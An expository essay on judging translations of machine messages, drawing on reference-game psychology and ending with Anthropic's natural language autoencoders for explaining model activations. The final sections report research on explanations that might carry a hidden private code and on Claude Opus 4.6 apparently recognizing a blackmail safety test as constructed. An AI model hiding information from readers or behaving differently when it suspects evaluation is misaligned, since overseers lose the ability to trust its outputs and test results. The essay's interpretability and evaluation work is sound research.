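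A safer check is to mix in a few rounds with obvious human descriptions and exclude anyone who fails them, using a rule fixed in advance. More check rounds are needed when there are fewer candidates. If the rule is to get at least four out of five right, someone who clicks at random among ten pictures will pass less than once in 2,000 attempts. With two pictures, they will pass 19% of the time, so five check rounds are too few. Check rounds would also have helped explain the results for natural descriptions of flags, where it is unclear whether people scored below GPT-4o because the descriptions were unclear or because their attention lapsed.

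Listeners improve with practice even when they learn nothing about the speaker, because they get used to the pictures and the screen. Vaduguru and colleagues could separate this improvement from the effect of the speaker because they had everyone play the same number of rounds with both speakers and randomized which speaker came first. A tester who always showed the raw messages before the translations would credit the translations with some of the benefit of practice.

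Ten questions per person are too few to show whether some people are better listeners than others. Individual scores in the flag test varied more with single words than with natural descriptions, and Carmeli and colleagues suggest that people with better strategies or more experience might do well with the harder messages. But if everyone had been equally good, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of √(0.43 × 0.57/10) = 0.16 with single words and 0.11 with natural descriptions, close to the actual figures of 0.18 and 0.10. With 100 questions each, luck would account for only about 0.05 with single words, and a spread of 0.18 would then be good evidence that some people understood the machine much better than others.

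## Experiments comparing participants with outsiders

People naturally shorten their descriptions over a conversation, a habit that Vaduguru and colleagues had to train their speaker to learn. Someone who hears only the short names has to guess what they stand for. Psychologists have compared participants in such conversations with outsiders since the 1980s. Their results matter for translation because a translator who has spent weeks with a machine's messages has experience with them that her readers lack.

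### From 54 words to four

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) gave pairs of people the same 12 tangrams. The *director* and the *matcher* could not see each other's figures, and the matcher had to put his in the same order as hers. They did this six times with different orders, talking as much as they needed. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, reproduce what one pair said about one of the figures:

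1. In round 1, the director said that it "resembles someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs", with one foot well above the other. The matcher asked whether it had a slanted diamond on the right, and she said yes, the diamond seemed to come off the back. This took the two of them 54 words and six turns.
2. In round 3, she called it "the person climbing the stairs" and he said okay. They used 11 words.
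3. In round 6, she said "stair climber". They used four words, including her "um" and his "okay".

By the last round, neither partner mentioned the feet or the diamond, but both could remember agreeing about them. Psychologists call the information that partners believe they share their *common ground*. A newcomer looking at the same 12 figures would have to decide which one looked most like someone on stairs, and might well choose a different one.

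The short names usually come from the long descriptions. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, analysed 83 games that pairs had played through an online chat. Of the words directors used for a figure in the last round, 57% had already appeared in their first description of it. Directors tended to drop whole phrases at once, and they were most likely to keep nouns. They were also more likely to keep a word they had at first used for only one figure than one they had used for several. The most distinctive word in a first description was still used in the last round 24% to 31% of the time, depending on how the researchers broke ties, compared with at most 7% for a word picked at random. Different pairs kept different parts of their descriptions, so they ended up with different names for the same figure.

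Boredom can't be the only reason people write less, though it may also contribute. In the same games, directors shortened a description more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after a mistake. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) had 151 pairs discuss five figures in every block of a game and five others only once. The messages became shorter mainly for the figures the partners had discussed before.

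Ji and colleagues also asked the partners to describe 20 figures that never came up in the game. After playing, partners described similar-looking figures in more similar ways than before, although the average change was only 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The increase seemed larger for figures that resembled the ones they had discussed repeatedly, but the interval for that difference included zero. If the effect is real, partners learn a list of names and also something about how the other person sees shapes. Showing new pictures in every round would then reduce an experienced listener's advantage without removing it, because the listener might have learned, for example, that this speaker tends to see people where others see animals.

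### Hearing every word without taking part

*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) uses the psychologist Herbert Clark's terms for people outside a conversation. An *overhearer* follows the conversation without the right to join in. A *bystander* is an overhearer whom the speakers know is there, and an *eavesdropper* is one who listens secretly or later. Someone who reads a log of machine messages is therefore an eavesdropper.

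An overhearer can hear every word and still misunderstand. When the matcher in the stairs example asked about the diamond, he was checking his own understanding, and the conversation moved on once he was satisfied. An overhearer still hesitating between two figures could not have asked anything. According to the *collaborative theory* that Clark and his colleagues developed, speakers and addressees work together until they believe the addressee has understood, whether or not an overhearer has.

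Schober and Clark tested this theory in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989). Some overhearers listened to a whole game, while others started in the third round. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues report in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025) that those who heard the whole game understood more than those who started late. They also say that outsiders in this and similar experiments did worse than the original partners but far better than chance.

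Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, cite the same experiment for a more pessimistic claim, that the final messages are often incomprehensible to overhearers who missed the first ones. Such overhearers could still score far above chance. With 12 figures, guessing gives about 8%, so an overhearer who got half of them wrong would score six times the chance rate.

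In another experiment from 1989, Fussell and Krauss had people write descriptions that they themselves would have to interpret later. According to Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, the last messages in a repeated game are as short as these private notes, or shorter. Partners apparently come to write to each other much as people write to themselves, leaving out what only a third person would need. The gloss "calm" for symbol 14 was this kind of note, since it was enough for a translator who remembered the pond and the boat.

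### When a newcomer replaces the partner

Overhearers hear descriptions meant for someone else. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark studied what speakers do when an outsider becomes their partner. They divided 96 students into groups of three, each with a director and two matchers. The director played six rounds with one matcher and then six with the other, using the same 12 tangrams. During the first six rounds, the second matcher was in one of four situations, with eight groups in each. The table compares the director's last round with the first matcher to the first round with the second.

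| Where the new partner had been | Seconds per round: old partner | Seconds per round: new partner | Director's words per figure: old partner | Director's words per figure: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent beside the director, with a view of her figures | 44 | 70 | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| In another room, with the figures and conversation on video | 55 | 128 | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| In the same room, able to hear but not see the figures | 50 | 217 | 9.8 | 45.5 |
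| Elsewhere, doing an unrelated task | 48 | 196 | 8.2 | 30.4 |

With a partner who knew nothing about the earlier conversation, directors used almost four times as many words as they had just been using. In these groups, the first round with the new partner still took less time than the first round with the original partner, which had lasted 304 seconds, probably because the director had practiced. By the sixth round, the new pair needed 40 seconds.

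The student on the video link had access to the same information as the one sitting beside the director, yet the first round with the video watcher took almost twice as long. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark suggest that speakers are less sure of what they share with someone who was not part of the conversation. A director could not easily tell whether a person in another room was paying attention. The person watching may also have followed less closely, which would have slowed the round whatever the director believed. The video watchers also came from a different university, although the four sets of groups had performed similarly until then.

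Hearing the conversation without seeing the figures seems not to have helped. Directors used more words with these bystanders than with strangers, although the difference in time was small enough to be chance. Someone who reads a machine's messages without seeing the situations they were about is in a similar position. The experiment doesn't show how well bystanders would understand the short names, because the directors rarely made them rely on those names alone.

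Matchers misplaced only 2.3% of the figures, and the error rate did not differ reliably between the four situations. The directors made up for what a newcomer didn't know by saying more, which took more time but kept errors low. A written translation can't get longer when a reader looks puzzled, so the same lack of shared history would lead to wrong choices.

People eventually carry their conventions over to new partners. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Fay and others in which people in communities of eight communicated by drawing and played with each of the other members in turn. After the first few changes of partner, they went back to more elaborate drawings. With later partners, they increasingly began with the simplified drawings they had used before. The evidence is thin because there were only four communities. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues suggest that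 people have general expectations about what a word means to anyone and adjust them for particular partners. In their account, an adjustment that works with one partner after another gradually becomes a general expectation.

### Strangers reading other people's games

Boyce and colleagues tested directly how well outsiders understand these conventions. They used a large collection of online games in which groups of two to six people had described the same 12 tangrams over six rounds. New participants read everything a group had written about a figure in one round, including any questions from the matchers, and tried to pick out the figure. After each choice, they learned whether they were right.

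In one experiment, 60 people read descriptions from the first and last rounds of games with two or six players. The descriptions came from many games and appeared in random order, so readers had little chance to learn any group's habits. They chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, which gives a score of 0.59 after the usual correction for guessing.

Boyce and colleagues report the effects of round and condition as odds ratios. An accuracy of 62% means odds of 0.62/0.38, or 1.63 to 1, and an odds ratio multiplies those odds. To make the effects easier to compare, the last column of the table applies each ratio to a starting accuracy of 62%. The resulting percentages are illustrations, not measured scores.

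| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval | 62% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round instead of first, two or six players | 0.77 | 0.53–1.10 | 56% |
| Last round instead of first, restricted or rich communication | 0.64 | 0.47–0.85 | 51% |
| Reading a game in order instead of shuffled | 2.24 | 1.63–3.04 | 79% |
| Having played instead of only reading | 4.35 | 2.77–6.89 | 88% |

The second row comes from another 60 readers. Half of their descriptions came from games with rich communication, in which matchers could write freely, one person described every figure and everyone saw everyone else's choices. In the other games, matchers could send only four emoji, and players took turns describing and received limited feedback. Last-round descriptions were harder overall, but less so in the restricted games. In the first experiment, last-round descriptions from groups of six were easier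 than those from pairs. Boyce and colleagues suggest that small groups with rich communication can move further from the words anyone would use.

Accuracy varied much more between figures than between rounds or types of game. According to the statistical model for the first experiment, an average reader would be right about 66% of the time on an average figure, 84% on a figure one standard deviation easier, and 42% on one that much harder. Readers varied less, from 50% for a reader one standard deviation below average to 79% for one the same distance above. Descriptions that resembled those of other groups were also easier to understand, particularly in the last round, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

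For the remaining two rows, Boyce and colleagues chose ten games in which outsiders should have had trouble. The original players had been accurate, their descriptions had become much shorter and their names for the figures were unusual. Each of 196 new participants read all 72 descriptions from one game, with 99 people reading them in order and 97 in a shuffled order. Reading in order improved accuracy, but having played the game improved it more. Together, the two ratios would raise an accuracy of 62% to 94%.

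The comparison with shuffled reading probably understates the value of history, because people who read the messages in shuffled order also saw the whole game. Someone who reads "stair climber" early on and the full description twenty trials later can still use it when the figure comes up again. In both conditions, readers' odds of a correct choice rose by about 2% per trial, which compounds to roughly a fourfold increase over the session. The advantage of the original players is also uncertain, since Boyce and colleagues point out that they may have spent more time and effort on the task than people reading strangers' messages.

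The design closely matches the human part of the experiment by Tan and colleagues, which used ten games and similarly sized groups of readers. The two papers share several authors and may well share data, so counting them as independent evidence about people would be a mistake.

Boyce and colleagues also gave the descriptions to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. Without adaptation to tangrams, it chose correctly 31% of the time. After the researchers trained an additional classifier on descriptions from the games, it reached 55% on descriptions held back from training. For the comparison with people, they used a version trained on the whole collection, including the answers, and it still did worse than the human readers. The 31% is more informative because it shows that some of the connection between a private name and its figure rests on associations that a model can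 learn from ordinary captions.

### Why speakers still start again

Strangers understood the short private names 62% of the time, which is far above chance but too low for the game in the earlier experiment. A matcher with that accuracy would get four or five of the 12 figures wrong, while the actual pairs made about one mistake in every 40 placements. This could explain why directors in that experiment returned to long descriptions when they got a new partner.

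How much worse outsiders do than the original players depends on what they read and what they have seen before. They need little history to identify a figure that everyone sees as, say, a person kneeling, and the difference between easy and hard figures was larger than the average drop in outsiders' performance from first-round to last-round descriptions. Names developed by pairs were harder for outsiders than names developed by six-player groups. Reading the earlier rounds gave outsiders some of the history, but they still did not do as well as the original players.

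Speakers who share a language with outsiders can reveal a good deal to them without wanting to. Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Clark and Schaefer in which pairs tried to hide their meaning from overhearers, who could often identify the targets anyway. GPT-4o's covert descriptions of flags had a similar weakness.

### What carries over to machine messages

The bias should run in the same direction for translators. A translator who has studied the situations behind the messages can fill in what her translation leaves out, so her own success with it will tend to overstate how well a stranger would do.

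The effect of context also applies to machine messages. An engineer who follows a system's log from the start is like the participants who read a game in order, while one who opens the log at a single line after an accident is more like those who read isolated descriptions. A tester should set up the task with this difference in mind, because a score from one setting is a poor guide to the other.

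The size of the advantage does not carry over to machine messages. All the human players spoke English before they met, and most of the words in their final names came from descriptions that a stranger could have followed. Someone who hears "stair climber" for the first time can at least look for stairs, whereas "symbol 14" offers no such clue. If a code were completely arbitrary, two agents could identify all 12 figures while an outsider stayed at chance, or 8%, a much larger gap than any in these experiments.

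A translation is in English, so the gap may be smaller for its readers than for people who see the raw symbols. But the players also saw the tangrams in roughly the same way, as people, animals and objects. A machine may group pictures by features that people don't notice, and a translator who has learned to recognise such a group may give it a name that makes sense only to her. The human experiments can't show how often this happens, so a tester can't correct for her experience by subtracting a fixed amount from her score. The translator and a group of strangers would need to read the same translations and choose from the same candidates. If she found 90% of the targets and they found 60%, the 30-point difference would measure what she knew but had not written down, provided that both had tried equally hard.

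## When the translator is also the judge

A person who translates a machine's code by hand usually starts from a log that pairs each message with the state in which the machine sent it. Suppose a machine describes photographs with three-letter messages, and a translator notices that it sent KTT for a red bus, a fire engine and a red letter box. She translates KTT as "red street object". Later in the log, she sees that the machine also sent KTT for a tomato, so she shortens the translation to "red". Then she finds that it sent KTM for a red woollen jumper. She looks for a property that the jumper lacks and the other objects share, and changes the translation of KTT to "shiny red".

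The jumper is the most useful picture here because the machine did *not* send KTT for it. A translator who collected only the pictures for which the machine sent KTT would have settled on "red" as the translation.

With a long log, she can count instead. In *Speaking Your Language* (2024), researchers made a dictionary of agents' messages using *normalized pointwise mutual information*, or NPMI. It compares how often a message *m* and a meaning *s* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

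NPMI = ln( p(m, s) / (p(m) p(s)) ) / −ln p(m, s)

The result is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the machine sends KTT for 100 of 1,000 photographs, 100 photographs show something shiny and red, and 80 fall into both groups. The NPMI for "shiny and red" is then ln 8 / −ln 0.08 = 0.82. If 200 photographs show something red and 85 of those come with KTT, "red" scores only 0.59.

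Counting can only rank meanings that someone has already listed. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* takes the symbols that agents used in 100,000 interactions about unseen photographs of celebrities and plots them against human-made labels such as "smiling" and "wearing hat", which the agents had never seen. This method could not find the meaning of a symbol that stood for something nobody had labelled, such as the direction of the light.

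### What the translator knows but has not written

After some weeks with the log, the translator may read the messages much better than she could with her written glossary alone. For example, she may have come to expect KTT only when the red object fills most of the picture, without putting this into words.

Psychologists have measured a gap of this kind. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, had people memorize 20 strings of letters, such as MTTVT, that followed hidden rules about which letters could come next. The participants then judged whether each of 50 strings followed the rules, and got 65% right, where guessing would give 50%. Afterwards, the researchers asked them for every rule and strategy they had used, and applied the stated rules mechanically to the same strings. This gave the right answer only 55% of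 the time. After the usual correction for guessing, the scores are 0.30 and 0.10, so the stated rules accounted for about a third of what people could do. People who judged the strings better did not tend to state better rules (the correlation was 0.03).

People may not realize they have such a skill. *Unconscious knowledge*, a research survey, cites an experiment in which a small group said they were guessing but still classified 65% of strings correctly. Psychologists disagree about what these people have learned. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, people who had studied only a list of letter pairs made the same judgments as people who had studied whole strings, which suggests that remembering fragments can be enough.

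Dienes and colleagues also drew out more of this knowledge by showing people the beginning of a string and asking, letter by letter, what could come next. Predictions based on these answers were right 63% of the time, nearly as often as the participants themselves. The participants had known much that they didn't report when asked the open question. A colleague could question a translator in the same way before she finishes her glossary, for example by asking whether the machine would send KTT for a red car in the distance.

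In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap when people learned invented words. The participants studied 15 labels, such as "watopo", for sets of coloured shapes. After two rounds of practice, they made the right match 47.0% of the time in a guessing task, but wrote the correct label only 10.4% of the time. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because spelling a word exactly is harder than recognizing it. But a translator who tests herself by choosing among candidates also takes the easier kind of test, while the quality of her glossary depends on what she can write down.

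### How a self-test raises the score

The most obvious mistake is to test the glossary on the rounds it came from. The gloss "bus, fire engine, letter box or tomato" fits all four pictures in the log but wouldn't help a listener pick out a cherry. The translator should set some rounds aside before she starts, preferably from a different source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated particular directions inside BERT, a language model. The patterns seemed consistent but changed when the sentences came from another dataset. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, gives an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Testing a gloss only on new sentences from the same dataset would probably have missed this.

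A translator tested on new rounds can still remember old ones. Suppose the fire engine in the log stood outside a brick station, and one of the candidates in a new round is a red door in the same building. She may pick the door because she recognizes the bricks. To prevent this, the tester can set aside all the photographs of a place instead of single photographs. Naive listeners, who have no such memories, should take the test in any case.

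Other listeners also don't know what the translator learned but did not write down. If the candidates include a red car in close-up and a red apple at the far end of a table, "shiny red" fits both, but the translator picks the car because she has learned that the message KTT goes with large objects.

A translator who chooses the distractors can make the test easier without meaning to. If she believes KTT means "shiny red", a lawn, a cloud and a blue van may seem like reasonable wrong answers. But "red" alone would exclude them too, so the round can't show whether shininess matters. People reading each other's English descriptions in *Colors in Context* (2017) picked the right colour 97% of the time when the colours were far apart and 83% of the time when they were close. A program should draw the distractors by a rule that the tester fixes before the translator writes any glosses. The rule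 should also include items that fit a competing gloss, such as a red jumper.

Scores are unreliable when the translator writes down what she thinks a message refers to and then grades her own answer against the record. Suppose she reads KTT as "a shiny red car", and the photograph shows a white ambulance with a red stripe. She could easily decide that this is close enough. Having her choose from a fixed set of candidates prevents this, as long as she can't drop rounds afterwards. If the answers have to be free text, someone else should grade them, with real readings and readings of other messages mixed together so that the grader can't tell which is which. A grader who accepts 30% of the mismatched readings is too lenient. A model can do the grading once people have checked its verdicts.

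### Winning together with the wrong meaning

Instead of testing herself on a log, the translator could play with the machine, reading its messages and replying in its code. Even if they kept winning, that wouldn't prove her glosses right. The agents studied by Kondylidis and colleagues could win every round while using the same signal for opposite states. The researchers checked whether the receiver did what the sender would have done on receiving the same signal. After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the full reward but passed this check only 49% of the time on average. The receiver always did what the sender intended in about 40% of the 1,000 repetitions and never did in another 40%, although the reward was the same.

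When a third agent joined such a pair, the three reached only 80% of the maximum reward after another 10,000 rounds. Groups that had started with three agents, all playing one another, passed the check 98% of the time and soon coordinated with a fourth. Groups of three in which two agents never played each other also earned nearly the full reward, but they passed the check only half the time.

A translator and a machine are also a pair, but they would probably do better than these agents, which shared only the signal and the reward, because a translator who sees the same pictures as the machine will notice many mismatches. She is less likely to notice one that involves something only the machine can detect. Kondylidis and colleagues suggest detecting misunderstandings with a team of three that coordinates successfully in every situation. A similar check would be to have a newcomer play with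 the same machine using only the translator's glossary.

Players can also succeed without relying on the usual meaning of a message. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) includes a sample in which a language-model agent sends "A B A", its code for a small red circle, when the target is a small blue circle. The agent's reason is that the target can be identified "by elimination". If the receiver chose correctly, a translator working from the successful rounds would record "A B A" as "small blue circle". Success doesn't confirm a theory of the code's grammar either. *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which a listener that grouped each message's symbols at random still communicated with high accuracy.

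Playing together may also change the code. In the experiment by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 15 people played with Llama 3 70B, a language model, after learning the invented labels. By the end, these pairs found the target among three distractors 66% of the time. Pairs of people improved from 52% in the first round to 80% in the fourth, but they quickly replaced the labels they had learned, keeping only parts of them. By the time they were most successful, a glossary of the original labels would have been least useful. To learn what a machine's messages meant, a translator should therefore work from recorded messages or from a machine that has stopped learning.

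When two copies of the model played together, they often used one label for several meanings. On average, 62% of their labels were distinct, compared with 84% for people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the distractors may not have required more specific labels. If a label covers three items and only one of them is on the screen, a gloss that names just that item will look right even though it is too narrow.

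### Rules found by a program

A program doesn't remember the brick station, so automatic rule-finding might seem to solve the problem. The algorithm in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* works in four steps:

1. It groups the messages by one property of the pictures, such as whether both shapes in a picture are filled in.
2. Within each group, it looks for positions where every message has the same symbol.
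3. It records these symbols, alone or in combination, as a pattern for that value of the property.
4. It discards positions that are the same in every group.

This removes some of the translator's bias. The program applies the same criterion to every message, and other researchers can rerun it. It can also show that a property is missing from the code. When one set of agents described pairs of simple shapes, none of the rules encoded the shapes' relative positions. A person who expected words for "above" and "beside" might have taken longer to conclude that the code had none.

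But the researchers still choose the properties. They added "both shapes are filled" to the list by hand, which let the program find that one pattern meant two different filled shapes. Such a list is easy to write for simple shapes, but for photographs of people, animals and round objects, the researchers sorted 96 annotated attributes into 18 categories, and another team might have sorted them differently. With the shapes, they also ignored any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for a given combination. A human translator makes similar decisions about exceptions, but this threshold is public and anyone can try another.

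The results with photographs also show that a list of rules proves little by itself. The agents found the right photograph about 95% of the time, but similar photographs did not get similar messages. The program still produced between 12 and 25 rules per sender, including one that linked a long sequence of symbols to skateboarding. The paper reports no test in which listeners used the rules, so it is unclear whether a person could use them to find the photograph of a skateboarder. A straightforward test would give listeners new photographs and the rules as a glossary.

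Another experiment suggests how much a search based on human categories can miss. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a classifier correctly identified an agent's situation from its symbols 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing and 100% for a code designed by people. The agents' symbols carried some of this information, but they did not follow the features people had chosen.

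### When two translators agree

If a second translator working independently arrives at the same glosses, the method is *reliable*, meaning that the result doesn't depend much on who applies it. Agreement isn't guaranteed. The annotators of BERT's sentences often disagreed about whether there was a pattern at all, and some were much readier to see one than others.

Chance agreement can be well above half when one answer is much more common. Suppose two translators sort messages into "living thing" and "object", and each uses "living thing" 80% of the time. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the messages even if they ignored the evidence. If they actually agree on 80%, the agreement corrected for chance is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.38. Comparing the wording can instead understate agreement, because "lake" and "still water" share no words but may lead listeners to the same picture.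 A better test compares the choices that naive listeners make with each set of glosses.

Two translators can also agree and both be wrong. The bus, the fire engine, the letter box and the tomato are all shiny and smooth. If KTT means "smooth red", both translators may write "shiny red" because nothing in the log distinguishes the two meanings. Giving each translator a different half of the log would help only if one half contained something red that is smooth but not shiny, such as a matt wall. If they can still use the machine, they can show it such a wall and see whether it sends KTT.

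Language models seem especially prone to shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters.

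None of these studies involved translation, and human translators who share a language and a way of seeing pictures will also make some of the same errors. Still, the same gloss from three models is probably weaker evidence than the same gloss from three people.

### When the translator's own score is useful

Sometimes the aim is to produce an expert, and it doesn't matter whether she can write down what she knows. An operator who works with one machine for years may never need to explain its messages to anyone. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes such a case with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level. The researchers extracted concepts from the program that did not appear in human games, and they had no common language for explaining them. To test whether people could learn and apply the concepts, they made chess puzzles for each one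 and had four of the world's top grandmasters study them.

For an expert like this, memory and unwritten knowledge are part of what the test should measure. The other precautions still apply, since reused puzzles, easy alternatives and generous marking would inflate a grandmaster's score as much as a translator's. Training more than one person, as the chess researchers did, also helps, because one person's success might depend on unusual talent.

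The translator's own score also helps in judging a glossary. If she can't find the targets herself, better wording is unlikely to help, because either the messages don't identify them or she hasn't understood the code. If she does well and strangers do badly, the glossary is the first thing to check.

### A worked test

The following test, with invented numbers, includes both kinds of reader. The log contains 60 messages, each with its photograph.

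1. A colleague sets aside 20 messages whose photographs come from places that don't appear among the other 40. They are new uses of codes that also occur among the 40. A program chooses three distractors for each of the 20 targets, so guessing would give 0.25.
2. The translator studies the 40 messages and writes her glossary. The colleague questions her about borderline cases, and she adds her answers. After that, nobody may change the glossary.
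3. Someone who has not seen the photographs looks up each of the 20 messages in the glossary and copies out the translation.
4. Thirty naive listeners each judge all 20 sets of photographs, ten with the right translation and ten with a translation of another message. Every set appears equally often in both conditions. The translator judges the same 20 sets with the right translations.
5. A program scores the choices against the log.

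| Reader | Correct choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Naive listeners | 186 of 300 | 0.62 |
| Naive listeners, shuffled translations | 81 of 300 | 0.27 |

Shuffled translations scored 0.27, close to the chance score of 0.25, so the targets did not stand out by themselves. The naive listeners scored 0.62 − 0.25 = 0.37 above chance, and the translator scored 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 above chance. The written gloss therefore accounted for 0.37/0.65, or about 57%, of the translator's above-chance performance. Using the shuffled score as the baseline instead gives 0.35/0.63, or 56%.

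The translator's score is the least precise number because it comes from only 20 choices. The Wilson interval for 18 out of 20 runs from 0.70 to 0.97. Even if the listeners' score were exact, the share could be between 51% and 82%. With 100 held-out messages and the same accuracy, the range would narrow to between 53% and 64%. One person can easily judge 100 sets of photographs, so the extra messages are worth collecting.

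The translator may also have written down some or all of the other 43%, since listeners can misapply a good glossary. Dienes and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment in which people reached only 60% on a control task, even though they had been given a rule that allowed almost perfect performance. Readers can also learn more from a text than its rules contain if it includes examples. For these reasons, Dienes and colleagues applied their participants' rules themselves. Three independent judges who scored a sample of the rules largely agreed.

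The colleague could do the same here, applying the glossary strictly to each candidate and counting a tie between two candidates as half a success. Suppose this gives 0.70. The glossary is then enough to achieve 0.45/0.65, or 69%, of the translator's above-chance performance. Listeners' mistakes account for 12 percentage points of the gap, and the remaining 31 points come from things she knew but had not written down.

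The individual rounds may show what the glossary is missing. If listeners kept hesitating between a near red object and a distant one when the message was KTT, the translator can add "in close-up" to the gloss. By then she has seen the 20 held-out photographs, so she needs new ones to test the revised glossary.

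## Translations scored by a decoder trained with the translator

Activations come with no photograph to pick out, so in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used the activation itself as the target. They trained one model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores.

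### From an activation to English and back

A *natural language autoencoder* uses three copies of the same language model. One round goes like this:

1. The *target model* reads a text. The researchers record its activation at one point in the text, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model.
2. The *verbalizer* receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
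3. The *reconstructor* reads the explanation, without the text or the activation, and produces a list of numbers as long as the original activation.
4. A program measures the squared distance between the two lists, which is the reconstruction error.

Only the verbalizer and the reconstructor learn. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. To provide its first examples, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote summaries of what a language model would probably be tracking at the end of each one, guessing from the text alone. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

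The main training uses the reconstruction error. The verbalizer writes explanations, and training makes those that lead to a smaller error more probable. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to do better with the explanations it has just read. The researchers report progress as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

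A reconstructor that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.40 from their mean and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.12, the FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.40 = 0.70. In Anthropic's systems, the FVE was typically 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6–0.8 by the end of the main training.

### A listener trained with the speaker

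This is a reference game in which the activation is the target, the verbalizer is both speaker and translator, and the reconstructor is the listener. The listener has no candidates to choose from, so it has to produce the target, as a police artist draws a face from a witness's description. Denamganaï calls this a *generative* game, and a game with candidates a *discriminative* one.

A tester can add candidates afterwards by checking which of many stored activations is closest to the rebuilt one. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed a similar system and ran this check with 1,000 activations, finding that the closest match was the right one 95.7% of the time. He takes this mostly as confirmation that the round trip works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

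The verbalizer and the reconstructor succeed or fail together, like the sender and receiver in the photograph game, so any convention that lowers the error works as well as plain English. In early experiments without the summaries, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers wrote garbled text even though the FVE rose. A high FVE alone doesn't show that a person could read the explanations, let alone that they are true.

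### What Anthropic's checks can show

Readable text can also carry a private code, for example in the order of the points. To check for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the explanations and measured the FVE again. Paraphrasing, translating into French and shuffling the bullet points lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening an explanation to two or three sentences lowered it substantially, as did removing contradictory claims. But these two changes also remove information, so they would lower the FVE even without a private code.

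This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact words or on the order of the points, but a code that depends on the content would still work after translation. One of Chalnev's texts was about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the description had Sarah giving away marbles. If a verbalizer regularly wrote about marbles when the text was about apples, the reconstructor could learn the substitution just as well in French, but a human reader would get the wrong idea in either language.

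In another check, the researchers used five tasks to test whether the explanations revealed something they knew the activation should contain. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, so the explanations evidently became more informative, but some gains were small. On a classification task, for example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. The researchers point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The scores are therefore useful for comparing stages of training, but they can't show that an explanation adds anything to the text.

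The researchers also had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the explanations' claims about the text and check whether they were true. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat while the FVE rose. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Readers can catch such a mistake by checking the text, but they have no similar record for checking a claim about what the model was planning or suspected.

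Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that shows how little the FVE depends on the truth of the claims. They trained two autoencoders for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from plausible summaries and the other from deliberately implausible ones. The autoencoders reached similar final FVEs, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second's. The first one's share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training, while its reconstruction improved. Denamganaï notes that the judge's reliability remains an open question. An overly strict judge could make both percentages too low, but that would not easily explain the tenfold difference between them.

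### What the two human graders checked

People read some of Anthropic's explanations so the researchers could count how often they indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognized a situation as a test, not to check whether the explanations were true. In one safety test, the model could have blackmailed an engineer but didn't. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

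For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random points in the model's response and had the verbalizer explain the activation at each one. An automatic grader then decided whether each explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Even if the people and the grader each labeled only one explanation in ten "test", their agreement corrected for chance would be 0.83. So the grader can probably sort thousands of explanations in place of the two researchers.

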